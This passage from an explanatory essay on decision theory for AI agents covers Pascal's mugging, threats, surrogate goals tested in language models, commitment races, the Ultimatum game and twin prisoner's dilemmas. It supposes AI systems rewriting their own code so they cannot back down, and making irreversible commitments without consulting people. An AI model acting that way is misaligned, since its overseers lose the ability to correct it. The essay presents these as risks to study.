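One solution is to put a ceiling on utility. Suppose the value of saving *N* lives is

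U(*N*) = *N* / (*N* + 1,000,000)

This never reaches 1, however large *N* becomes. The donation is worth about one billionth on this scale, so the target refuses any story she thinks is less likely than one in a billion, whatever number the stranger names.

The drawback is that the agent cares very little about differences between large numbers. She would rather save a billion people for certain than take a 99.9% chance of saving ten billion, because she values these options at about 0.9990 and 0.9989. The agent's designer also has to choose the constant in the formula, and no choice is obviously right. The ceiling also doesn't stop more believable muggers, since a stranger whose story has a one in a million chance of being true can still collect the $5.

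The other solution changes the agent's probabilities. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that one person is very unlikely to control the fate of *N* others, because at most a small fraction of all those people could be in that position. If the agent starts with a probability of 10⁻⁶/*N* for any such claim, the expected number of lives at stake is one millionth, whatever number the mugger names, so the donation looks better.

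This keeps the agent's concern for large numbers of people but makes her far too hard to convince. Suppose her instruments detect an asteroid that would prevent 10¹⁵ future lives, and such readings are a billion times more likely if the asteroid is real. Her probability rises from 10⁻²¹ to only about 10⁻¹². She would still act, since 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ is a thousand lives, but she would be almost certain that the asteroid did not exist. For the same reason, the mugger needs only a little evidence to get her money. If he performs a trick that only one fraud in 10,000 could manage, the expected number of lives rises from a millionth to a hundredth, and she pays him.

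A steeper penalty, such as 10⁻⁶/*N*², defeats the trick when *N* is large, but it also makes her ignore the asteroid because so many lives depend on it. A penalty based on the number of people also does not cover a mugger who threatens a single being with an unlimited capacity for pain.

A ceiling on utility is the more dependable protection for a system that any stranger can approach, because its designers can work out in advance the most it could lose at a given level of credulity. But the ceiling changes what the system values, and a system that makes decisions for whole populations might then treat the largest disasters as almost equally bad.

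Anyone who wants $5 will name whatever figure is needed to get it, so the figure reflects what persuades the target and is almost no evidence of the stranger's powers. A sensible system would give it no weight without independent evidence. This is good practical advice, but it doesn't fix the expected-utility calculation, because an agent with no upper limit on its utility must still weigh a policy of ignoring such claims against the tiny chance that one of them is true.

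### When a threat pays

Most threats concern things the threatener really can do. Suppose a threat costs 1 to make and another 3 to carry out, and the threatener gains 10 if the target gives in. If the target gives in with probability *q*, and the threatener always carries out a threat that fails, the threat is worth

10*q* − 3(1 − *q*) − 1 = 13*q* − 4

This is positive only if *q* is above 4/13, or about 31%. A threatener who doesn't intend to carry out the threat avoids losing the 3, so a bluff is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 10%. But a target who recognises the bluff has no reason to give in.

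Suppose the target loses 10 if it gives in and 20 if the threat is carried out. A CDT agent that receives a threat it believes gives in to avoid the larger loss, and an EDT agent usually does the same. A threatener who can predict this has an incentive to make the threat. If the target instead has a firm policy of refusing, *q* is zero and the threatener expects to lose 4, so a threatener who predicts the refusal won't make the threat. An FDT agent would refuse for this reason, and a CDT agent could get the same protection by visibly committing in advance to refuse.

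The threatener has a similar problem, because carrying out the threat after a refusal would only lower its payoff by 3. A threatener that decides afresh at each step would not carry it out, and a target that knew this could safely refuse. The threat is credible only if the threatener can commit to it in advance or has a reputation to protect.

A policy of refusal deters only threateners who predict it and care about the result. Others may misjudge the target, enjoy causing harm, or have committed to the threat before learning anything about the target. Suppose 100 agents could threaten the system, and all of them would do so if it were known to give in. The system loses 10 units of value each time it gives in and 20 each time it refuses and the threat is carried out. A policy of giving in therefore loses 1,000. If 10 agents would threaten regardless, refusing loses only 200. If 60 would,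 refusing loses 1,200 and giving in is better. With these payoffs, refusal is the better policy as long as fewer than half would threaten regardless.

That share depends on how harmful the threat is. If the target would lose 1,000 instead of 20 when the threat is carried out, refusal is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 100 adversaries would threaten regardless. A policy of never giving in is therefore easiest to justify against petty extortion and hardest against catastrophic threats, where confidence about how everyone else will respond matters most.

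*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives a reason not to be too confident. It criticizes the advice to commit to fair demands and reject unfair ones, but the point also applies to threats. An agent that fixes its policy regardless of what others do, so that they cannot exploit it, should expect some of them to do the same. A threatener may decide to threaten unconditionally because it believes that most targets will eventually comply.

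The target could soften its policy by giving in at random 30% of the time. A threatener who predicted this would still expect to lose 0.1, so they would not make the threat. Against someone who threatened regardless, the target would lose 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 17 on average, instead of 20. But this policy leaves almost no margin for error. If the threatener found a way to carry out the threat for 2 instead of 3, threatening would be worthwhile again.

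All of this assumes that the target can tell who is threatening it and what they can do. That assumption fails for threats from agents that cannot be contacted, of which Roko's basilisk is the most notorious.

Current language models do not handle threats consistently. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) reports preliminary tests in which some models seemed inclined never to give in. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. This problem is more basic than a model's choice of decision theory. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that training data contains few pointless threats, since people who make odd threats in stories usually have a reason.

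### Threats and hard bargains

A system that refuses all threats must be able to recognise them. Like someone making a threat, a seller who says "$95 or no deal" promises an unwelcome outcome if the buyer refuses, but a buyer who treats every firm price as extortion will miss many good deals.

The usual test for a threat is whether the target would end up worse off than if the other party had never turned up. Someone who refuses to sell a car leaves the buyer where he started, but someone who smashes his windows because he wouldn't pay leaves him worse off. A second test is whether the other party would have a reason to carry out the action anyway. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a threatened action as one that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. The seller would happily keep the car for another customer, but smashing windows takes effort and brings no other benefit.

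These tests can give different results when the parties already depend on each other. Striking workers lose wages and stop work only to win higher pay, so the strike is a threat by the second test. The result of the first test depends on whether the firm was entitled to their labour. A company that says it will sue unless a rival settles may be enforcing a genuine right or exploiting the cost of a trial. An AI negotiator cannot classify such cases from the payoffs alone. It also needs a view about what each side is owed, which the two sides may dispute.

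An adversary can also disguise a threat. In one scenario from Oesterheld and colleagues, a fraudulent company offers a restaurant owner a place in its business directory for a large fee. When he declines, the company threatens to spread rumours about him unless he buys. A more careful criminal might set a program to delete someone's files tomorrow and then offer to sell the code that stops it. The deletion is already scheduled when the victim hears the offer, so buying the code looks like an ordinary purchase.

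A stronger test is to ask whether the other party would have created the situation if it had expected a refusal. The crook would not have, so his offer counts as a threat. But the strikers might not have stopped work either, so the test still does not separate extortion from legitimate pressure. To apply it, the target must also know why the other party acted, which an adversary has good reason to hide.

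### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that threats will sometimes happen and try to make them less destructive. Carrying out a threat harms the target and, as Clifton notes, can expose the threatener to retaliation or legal action. In 2017, Tobias Baumann, who studies ways to prevent extreme suffering, proposed giving an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to make others threaten it instead of anything the agent's owner cares about.

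Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could make his AI care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as it does about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. The AI is just as likely to give in, and carrying out the threat costs her the same, but Bob is unharmed if the AI refuses and she goes ahead.

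If the target in the threat game gives in half the time, the threatener gains an average of 13 × 0.5 − 4 = 2.5, whether the threat is ordinary or aimed at the surrogate goal. The target loses an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 from an ordinary threat, but only 0.5 × 10 = 5 from a threat against the surrogate goal. The surrogate goal therefore leaves the target 10 better off on average and the threatener no worse off.

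This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who choose programs to act for them. It defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change *f* to the programs *p* that leaves every player at least as well off whatever the original programs were:

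U*ᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ U*ᵢ*(*p*) for every player *i* and every *p*

The improvement is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the original programs would have behaved. One way to build it is renegotiation. The programs first compute what they would have done by default, then replace any wasteful result with one that both sides prefer. For example, two countries that would otherwise have gone to war could agree to accept the result of a simulated war, while countries that would have reached a deal anyway would keep that deal.

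Unlike a policy of never giving in to threats, a surrogate goal does not make the threatener worse off, so it gives the threatener no reason to resist it. Bob also does not need to estimate how strong Alice's position is, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone. But a surrogate goal does nothing to stop the extortion itself, and Bob's AI still gives in half the time.

### Putting a surrogate goal into a language model

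Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each scenario included an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. They sampled 20 replies per scenario and compared how often the model modified to have the surrogate goal gave in to the money-burning threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one. The two rates should match if the surrogate goal works as intended.

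The simplest of the three main methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. Another was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of the desired replies. The third used three separate prompts. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model may be less likely to give in when its prompt shows that the threat is harmless to its user.

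Fine-tuning and the three-step method both matched the original behaviour closely, while the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. One possible side effect is that an agent with this surrogate goal might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To check for such effects, Oesterheld and colleagues tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and more than 10% for the simple prompt when the model answered without reasoning first.

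The models were old by the time the results appeared in April 2026. They included GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many of the threats that it gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better. A more important limitation is that the models could only give in or refuse. A real business might answer a threat of hostile advertising with its own campaign, but the equivalent response to a threat to burn money is not obvious. The experiments also didn't include a threatener who had to decide whether the surrogate goal was real.

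### Why the other side might not accept it

Alice will switch to threatening to burn money only if she trusts that Bob's AI cares about that as much as about the advertisements. She has good reason to doubt it, because once she makes the new threat, refusing does Bob no harm, so he would like an AI that claims to have the surrogate goal and then ignores it. If Alice could inspect the three-step method's code, she could see the step that rewrites her threat, but she would also need to know that Bob's AI was running that code.

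Even if Alice trusts the surrogate goal completely, she has no reason to prefer the new threat, because both are worth the same to her. Bob could change this by making his AI slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. If it gave in 45% of the time instead of 50%, Alice's expected gain from an ordinary threat would fall from 2.5 to 1.85, and she would do better to threaten to burn money. But a threatener who had never heard of surrogate goals would keep making ordinary threats, and Bob would lose 15.5 on average from each instead of 15. The simple model also leaves out risks that could matter. For example, if hostile advertisements might get Alice sued and burning money would not, the surrogate threat is less risky for her, and she may make more threats than before.

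A harder problem is that Bob may choose a tougher AI once he knows that failed threats won't hurt him. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes this problem for a similar proposal, in which two AIs that cannot agree make a series of concessions instead of fighting. One AI may refuse to take part because it expects the other to demand more once the risk of a fight has gone. The paper suggests that the other AI could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure. Bob would similarly have to promise that his AI will give in no less often than it would have without surrogate goals. To verify this, Alice would need to know how he would have designed the AI if surrogate goals had never been available, and she may not be able to learn that by inspecting the AI he did build.

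## Questions from competitors: bargaining, commitment and the cost of knowing more

Alice cannot learn enough about Bob's AI to trust its surrogate goal. Most negotiators would likewise like to know more about the other side than they do. An agent acting alone seldom has a reason to refuse free information, but a negotiator may well have one, because the other side can react to what she knows. Agents that understand this have a reason to commit themselves early, before they have learned or thought much.

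### Free information for a lone agent

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof about free information in 1967. He considered an agent who can either choose an act now or make a free observation first and then choose. He showed that, under certain assumptions, looking first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing now. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces earlier versions, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. If *E* stands for the possible results of the observation and *A* for the available acts, the theorem is:

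Σ P(*E*) × max EU(*A* | *E*) ≥ max Σ P(*E*) × EU(*A* | *E*)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result, while on the right she picks a single act without seeing the result. An agent who looks could still take that single act every time, so looking can't lower her expected utility, and will raise it unless one act is best whatever she sees.

The woman deciding whether to bring an umbrella expects a utility of 7 without a forecast. A free and perfect forecast would let her leave the umbrella at home on dry days and bring it on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8.

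Good's proof assumes that the agent will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. It also assumes that getting the information doesn't itself change the outcomes of her acts. Schwarz describes exceptions in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may sensibly refuse to hear who the murderer is, because knowing would spoil the novel.

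In another of his cases, an agent facing Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor has taken this into account. An EDT agent who saw the contents would take both boxes, because that would get her $1,000 more whatever she saw. The predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she chooses without looking, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million in it, so she refuses to look, even though looking is free.

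### Chicken with one driver watching

The same thing can happen without an expert predictor. Suppose Nora and Paul are playing Chicken with the payoffs Clifton uses. Nora's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Paul swerves | Paul goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Nora swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Nora goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can see what the other is doing, one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither can improve on alone) is for each to go straight 10% of the time. Against a driver who does this, swerving is worth 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1, and going straight is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so neither driver has a reason to change. In the two other equilibria, one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves.

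Nora now gets a free camera that shows her Paul's choice before she makes her own, and Paul knows about it. She will swerve if she sees him going straight, because −1 is better than −10, and go straight if she sees him swerving. Paul can work this out, so he expects 1 from going straight and −1 from swerving. He goes straight and Nora gets −1, which is 0.9 less than she could expect without the camera.

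Good's theorem doesn't apply here because Paul's behaviour depends on whether Nora can see him. If he didn't know about the camera, he would still swerve 90% of the time, and she would gain from seeing his choice: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8. She loses only because he knows that she will see his choice and respond to it.

Game theorists have found many versions of this effect. *Information geometry of noncooperative games* (2013) shows that, in general, seeing the first move hurts the second player in games where moving first is an advantage. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information can help both players, help only the one who receives it, help only the other, or hurt both. Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are the only class without these surprises, and only under certain conditions.

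Information can also hurt a player by making the other side more cautious. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player can pay for a chance to see the other's move. If the price falls too far, the other player chooses a safe option more often to avoid being exploited, and the first player ends up with less. She would do better if she could commit to ignoring what she learned.

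### How a commitment race starts

Nora could do better than ignoring her camera. If she locked her steering wheel and showed Paul it was locked, he would swerve and she would get 1. Paul could do the same to her.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described how this can turn into a race. His argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of each act. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about, so it treats a bad choice that a bully forced on it like one that arose by accident. The race follows in five steps:

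1. An agent of this kind gives way to a commitment it knows about whenever resisting would cost it more. Nora swerves if she knows that Paul has locked his wheel.
2. Each agent can therefore gain by committing, provided the other finds out before making its own choice.
3. An agent that finds out about the other's commitment first will give way. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.
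4. An agent can find out about a commitment just by working out what the other would do. Each therefore also has a reason to commit before it thinks much about the other.
5. If both commit in ignorance, their commitments may clash. Nora and Paul both lock their wheels, and each gets −10.

"First" in this argument refers to the order of reasoning, not clock time. Suppose Paul will lock his steering wheel on Tuesday, and on Monday Nora predicts this and decides to swerve. Paul's commitment still comes first, because Nora's decision depends on it. A faster or more thorough thinker may therefore be at a disadvantage, since she is more likely to discover her opponent's commitment while she can still give way to it.

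All the agents would benefit from learning more before they committed, but each benefits from committing sooner. They could therefore make poor commitments even if they were capable of making good ones.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what bullying is, and discover this only when they meet years later. Both standards could be reasonable. Suppose the AIs have to divide 100 hours on a computer, and the second AI can use at most 50 of them. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division with the largest product of the two gains, which gives each AI 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could have received, which is two thirds here, so the first AI gets about 67 hours and the second about 33. If the first AI has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the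 second to Nash, they demand about 117 hours between them, and each regards the other as a bully it is bound to punish.

Kokotajlo claims that the stakes justify more work on preventing this outcome, though not that it is the most likely one. People seldom ruin each other this way, partly because they care about their reputations and partly because they can't easily bind themselves. A toddler who threatens to hold her breath until she gets candy can't keep it up for long. An AI, however, might be able to rewrite its own code so that it could not back down, and prove to others that it had.

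Kokotajlo also sees reasons for optimism. Real agents rarely start out caring only about consequences, and people have learned norms that protect them from bullies. An agent that expects to meet many people with such norms has less reason to bully anyone. He expects AI systems to handle these problems better than people do. Dai is less hopeful because people often give in to threats, even empty ones, and an AI that learned bargaining from people might do the same.

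### Making unfair demands unprofitable

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. He makes his case with the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 provided by an experimenter. The two players get that split if the responder accepts it and nothing if she refuses.

According to *Ultimatum Game*, a CDT or EDT responder accepts $1, because once she sees the offer, refusing can only cost her a dollar. A proposer who can predict this offers $1. An updateless responder can do better by adopting a policy of refusing anything below $9. A CDT or EDT proposer who foresees this offers $9, because keeping $1 is better than nothing. When two updateless agents meet, each would like to settle its policy first, so they are again in a race to commit.

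Yudkowsky's informal solution is for the responder to refuse unfair offers some of the time. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair. She accepts any offer of $5 or more. She accepts a lower offer with a probability just small enough that the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 he would have made by being fair:

| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance she accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
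|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 5/6 (83%) | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 5/7 (71%) | just under $5 | about $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 5/9 (56%) | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

The proposer gains nothing by demanding $9, even if he commits to the demand before she has thought about it. The same rule applies when she makes the offer. If she faces a robot that refuses anything below $9, she should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. If she always paid, people would have a reason to turn themselves into such robots. The rule applies only to agents, so a farmer has no reason to refuse a small harvest as unfair.

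She could refuse every unfair offer, but she would then lose deals with proposers who had honestly reached a slightly different view of what was fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a one-dollar disagreement ruins only about one deal in six. Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining method can always avoid waste while giving agents no reason to lie about what they want.

People who play the Ultimatum game behave a little like this. Responders almost always accept $5 and refuse more often as the offer falls. 85% of proposers offer at least $4. If responders know that the rules prevent the proposer from offering more than $2, they accept $2 much more often. This suggests that responders who refuse are punishing the proposer's decision and don't simply dislike unequal splits.

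People also refuse low offers more often than Yudkowsky's rule requires, which may make sense if some responders are too forgiving. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, which is worth $4.90 to the proposer, but a few accept it 90% of the time, which is worth $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is this forgiving, offering $3 earns the proposer more on average than the $5 from an even split. The other responders would then have to refuse more often to make the low offer unprofitable.

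The proposal shows that an agent can resist a committed opponent without refusing every deal. But *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal decision theory, and Yudkowsky has said he doesn't know how to. Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, doesn't know how to extend the rule beyond this game. Like a policy of refusing threats, the rule deters only proposers who can predict it. A CDT agent would follow it only if she had bound herself in advance or had a reputation to protect.

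### When both sides think they are being fair

Anthony DiGiovanni, who has worked on conflict between AI systems, objects in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents need not share a standard of fairness. Suppose a proposer and a responder are splitting $10, and each thinks $6 is their own fair share. The proposer offers $4, believing this is fair, and would keep $6. The responder thinks he is entitled to only $4, so she accepts with a probability just under 4/6, which keeps his average gain just under $4. More than a third of deals fail, and she gets about $2.67 on average, although an equal split would have given them $5 each. If each thinks $7 is their fair share, well over half of deals fail.

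If the proposer in this example adjusted to her rule by offering her $6, he would get $4 for certain and no deals would fail. But DiGiovanni points out that he may refuse to adjust, just as she refuses to adjust her rule. Yudkowsky's rule prevents conflict if the other side responds to it or already accepts the same standard, and neither is guaranteed.

It is reasonable to expect very capable agents to agree on how to solve many problems, because some methods work better than others. But the best bargaining method depends on whom an agent bargains with, so they may not all arrive at the same standard for bargaining. An AI that has mostly dealt with opponents who give in easily will learn something different from one that has mostly dealt with stubborn ones. Two AIs that accept the same decision theory may still model the negotiation differently or notice different evidence about each other.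 They may also face a serious negotiation before either is very good at bargaining.

DiGiovanni distinguishes these problems from ones like the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players only need a way to rely on each other. Negotiators may trust each other completely and still disagree about which of several good deals to make. Private information makes this worse. The two countries that could avoid a war by simulating it may never agree to the simulation if one suspects the other of exaggerating its strength.

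He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, because more agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. But he thinks people are too confident when they say that conflict cannot happen because it would leave both sides worse off. An agent can reasonably take a risk that turns out badly. If Nora thinks there is only a 5% chance that Paul will go straight, going straight is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 to her, and swerving is worth −0.05. If Paul thinks the same about her, both go straight and crash.

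### What updatelessness repairs and what it leaves

Updatelessness would have protected Nora from the trap. She can still watch Paul with the camera, as long as she responds the way she would have chosen beforehand. If that policy is to go straight whatever she sees, Paul cannot take advantage of the camera.

Yudkowsky says in the discussion of Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent should never need to stay ignorant, because learning something does not force it to act differently. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but it must still decide in advance which information may influence its actions. If it lets more information influence them, it can respond better to what it learns, but others can exploit it more easily. Soto argues that no single rule for this choice works for every agent, because the right choice depends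 on the agent's initial beliefs.

In Chicken, the best policy can depend heavily on those beliefs. Suppose Nora can either watch Paul and give way if he goes straight, or go straight regardless. She thinks there is a 90% chance that Paul will predict her policy and choose his best reply, and a 10% chance that he has already locked his wheel. If she plans to give way, he will go straight in either case, and she will get −1. If she plans to go straight regardless, she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so she chooses that. But if the true chance that he would respond to her policy was only 50%, going straight would be worth −4.5, and she should have chosen to give way. Going straight is the better policy only if that chance is above 9/11, or about 82%.

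If Paul starts with similar beliefs about Nora, he also decides to go straight regardless of what he learns about her. Each may then learn that the other will not swerve, but both follow policies that disregard this, and they crash. DiGiovanni describes two updateless agents meeting as a return to the ordinary game of Chicken, in which neither driver can see the other.

Updatelessness does fix a simpler mistake, in which an agent commits in a hurry and overlooks a fair compromise it would have welcomed. A suitably flexible updateless agent can ask what a wiser version of its earlier self would have committed to, and accept the compromise once it thinks of it. But the agent still has an incentive to keep its demands independent of the other side's. DiGiovanni also doubts that an agent could easily prove to others that it was updateless, since almost every other situation rewards agents that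 respond to what they learn.

The agent cannot escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned, and others could exploit the dependence. One participant in the discussion proposed that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on its observations. This rule would never discourage the agent from thinking clearly, though the participant accepted that the agent would lose something in a few unusual cases. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that other agents might not respect it. An agent that updates on its calculations can still work out that Paul will lock his wheel, and then give way.

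### Making software immune to harmful information

Another participant in these discussions argued that engineers should be able to build systems that no true information can harm. At worst, such a system could act as it would have without the information. If it calculated that learning something would leave it worse off, it could use the calculation to identify which response was at fault and change that response in advance.

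The participant also described how such a system would play Chicken. It would first propose a fair arrangement, such as a coin toss that both drivers can see, to decide who swerves. This is worth 0 to each of them on average. If Paul has locked his wheel instead, Nora goes straight just often enough to leave him worse off than the coin toss would have. If she does this 10% of the time, his expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. If Paul can foresee this, he will choose the coin toss.

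If Paul locked his wheel without considering Nora's policy, she gets an average of −1.9, whereas she would have got −1 by always giving way. Her policy is still better than always giving way if at least 48% of the drivers she meets would respond to it. That is much lower than the 82% she needed for always going straight, so good design helps. But she still has to estimate how many drivers will respond before she knows much about them.

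Soto accepts that engineers may find designs that are safe for nearly all practical purposes. He doubts that they can make a system immune regardless of its initial beliefs, because it would have to fix all its policies at the outset and never revise them. Being able to fall back on what it would have done before it learned more helps a system only if that plan was good and the other side believes the system will follow it. If Paul thinks Nora will respond to her camera, he will go straight even if she has decided to ignore it.

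### Whether a superintelligence would find this easy

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that agents in a commitment race are under much less time pressure than Kokotajlo suggests. An agent loses its chance to commit freely only when it simulates the other side in enough detail to see what that side has committed to. A superintelligence could therefore think about bargaining for as long as it liked, then commit before simulating anyone else.

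Both sides could still commit to demanding too much, so the essay adds a rule that limits the damage. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each has committed to taking 51%. They split it equally, but each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. Each then destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so they lose 6% of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2%, but they avoid a fight that could have destroyed all of it. The additional penalty gives each side a reason not to demand far more than its share in the hope that the other side is timid.

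An update to the essay on 13 April lowered the estimated chance that its solution works to 75%. The solution requires an agent to think carefully about bargaining without accidentally imagining the other side so accurately that the other side's commitments influence it. Three days later, a second update reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose Nora has committed never to give way. She could do better by making an exception for drivers who locked their wheels before they could have known about the exception. This seems to do her no harm, since the exception can't have encouraged those drivers. But if agents make such exceptions, anyone who locks the wheel without knowing why it helps benefits from doing so, and the race may begin again.

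A commenter had replied to this that when Nora refuses to give way to a locked wheel, she is punishing the earlier decision to lock it. If most drivers who lock their wheels do so to get their way, she should be suspicious of every locked wheel, and the tactic will stop working. The author found this promising but was unsure how her refusal could influence a driver too simple to predict it. Only the pie rule survives from the original argument. It could stop a small disagreement from becoming a disaster if both sides adopted something like it.

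Soto gives a more general reason not to assume that intelligence will solve the problem. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but not copies of itself, because the copies improve too. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a larger share. The first ability might grow faster than the second, but nobody has shown that it will, and Soto has no proof that it won't.

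### Before the first serious negotiation

Most bargaining does not require any of this. *Ultimatum Game* describes a used car that the buyer and seller could profitably trade at any price between $5,001 and $7,999. An AI that handles the sale badly loses at most about $3,000. Here, a negotiation counts as serious if failure could do great and irreversible harm.

Before a system bargains with a competitor, its developers should decide which commitments it may make without asking anyone. The safest default is to make no irreversible ones. DiGiovanni suggests a minimal version of this, in which people instruct an AI to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic problems when it thinks it must act without consulting them. The people it consults would then have to understand the subject well enough to give useful answers. A system that can't commit quickly may sometimes lose to one that can,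 but in Chicken it loses 1 or 2 points that way, while each driver loses 10 if both commit hastily.

The system also needs a rule about what to think about first. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could put off thinking in detail about particular opponents and their possible commitments until it has studied bargaining in general and adopted a strategy with good properties. This is probably safer than committing at once, because studying bargaining in general is less likely to reveal any one opponent's demands. It isn't completely safe, since even simple game theory shows roughly what a stubborn opponent would do.

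Its developers must then choose what the system will treat as fair and how it will respond to unfair offers. A system that refuses some unfair offers at random is harder to exploit than one that accepts everything, and it wastes less than one that refuses every unfair offer. DiGiovanni warns that training an AI to make fair demands is not enough, because its counterpart may have chosen a different standard just as carefully, as the two agents who each expected $6 had done. The developers therefore need to estimate how widely such standards vary and limit the damage when demands conflict, for example with a safe Pareto improvement.

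Verification is the requirement that takes the longest to arrange. A promise to accept a fair compromise, or to ignore certain information, affects the other side only if they can verify it before they settle their own demands. Developers would therefore have to build the means of verification well before the negotiation starts.

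## Questions from collaborators and copies

Even collaborators that want almost the same thing can leave each other badly off. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that each supply one part of a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the overall quality is the lower of the two. An agent's score is the overall quality, plus 4 if it picked the lower quality or 2 if both picked the same.

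If both pick 7, each scores 9. But an agent that expects its partner to pick 7 can score 10 by picking 6. A partner that expects this does better by picking 5, which scores 9, than by matching the 6, which scores 8. The same reasoning leads down to 0, the only equilibrium, where each scores 2 and neither can gain by picking a higher number. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that with more levels of quality, the agents' goals can be as close to perfectly aligned as one likes without changing the result.

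The agents end up at 0 because each treats its partner's choice as fixed and then undercuts it. Two copies of the same system have a reason to doubt this reasoning, because if one finds an argument for undercutting persuasive, the other probably will too. Copies may well meet in practice, when different customers send the same AI model to deal with each other.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The twin prisoner's dilemma reduces this problem to two options. An agent and its copy each cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, and neither choice has any effect on the other. The payoffs below come from a 2026 experiment on Kimi K2.6, a language model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agent's points come first in each cell:

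| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
| Agent defects | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

By cooperating, the agent in effect pays one point to give its copy two. Let *m* be the probability that the copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An EDT agent calculates:

Cooperate: *m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × (−1) = 2*m* − 1

Defect: *m* × 0 + (1 − *m*) × 2 = 2 − 2*m*

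Cooperating is worth more when 4*m* exceeds 3, so an EDT agent cooperates if it thinks the chance of a match is above 75%. A CDT agent starts from the probability *q* that its copy will cooperate, which its own choice can't change. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* − 1 and defecting 2*q*, so defecting is always one point better, even if the agent is certain its copy will match it. Two CDT copies therefore get nothing, while two EDT copies that are sure of matching get a point each. FDT agents also cooperate with exact copies.

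The threshold depends on the payoffs. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the version Yudkowsky and Soares used, in which each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. With those payoffs, an EDT agent cooperates if the chance of a match is above 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. If a lone defector in the Kimi game got 10 points instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 11/12, or about 92%.

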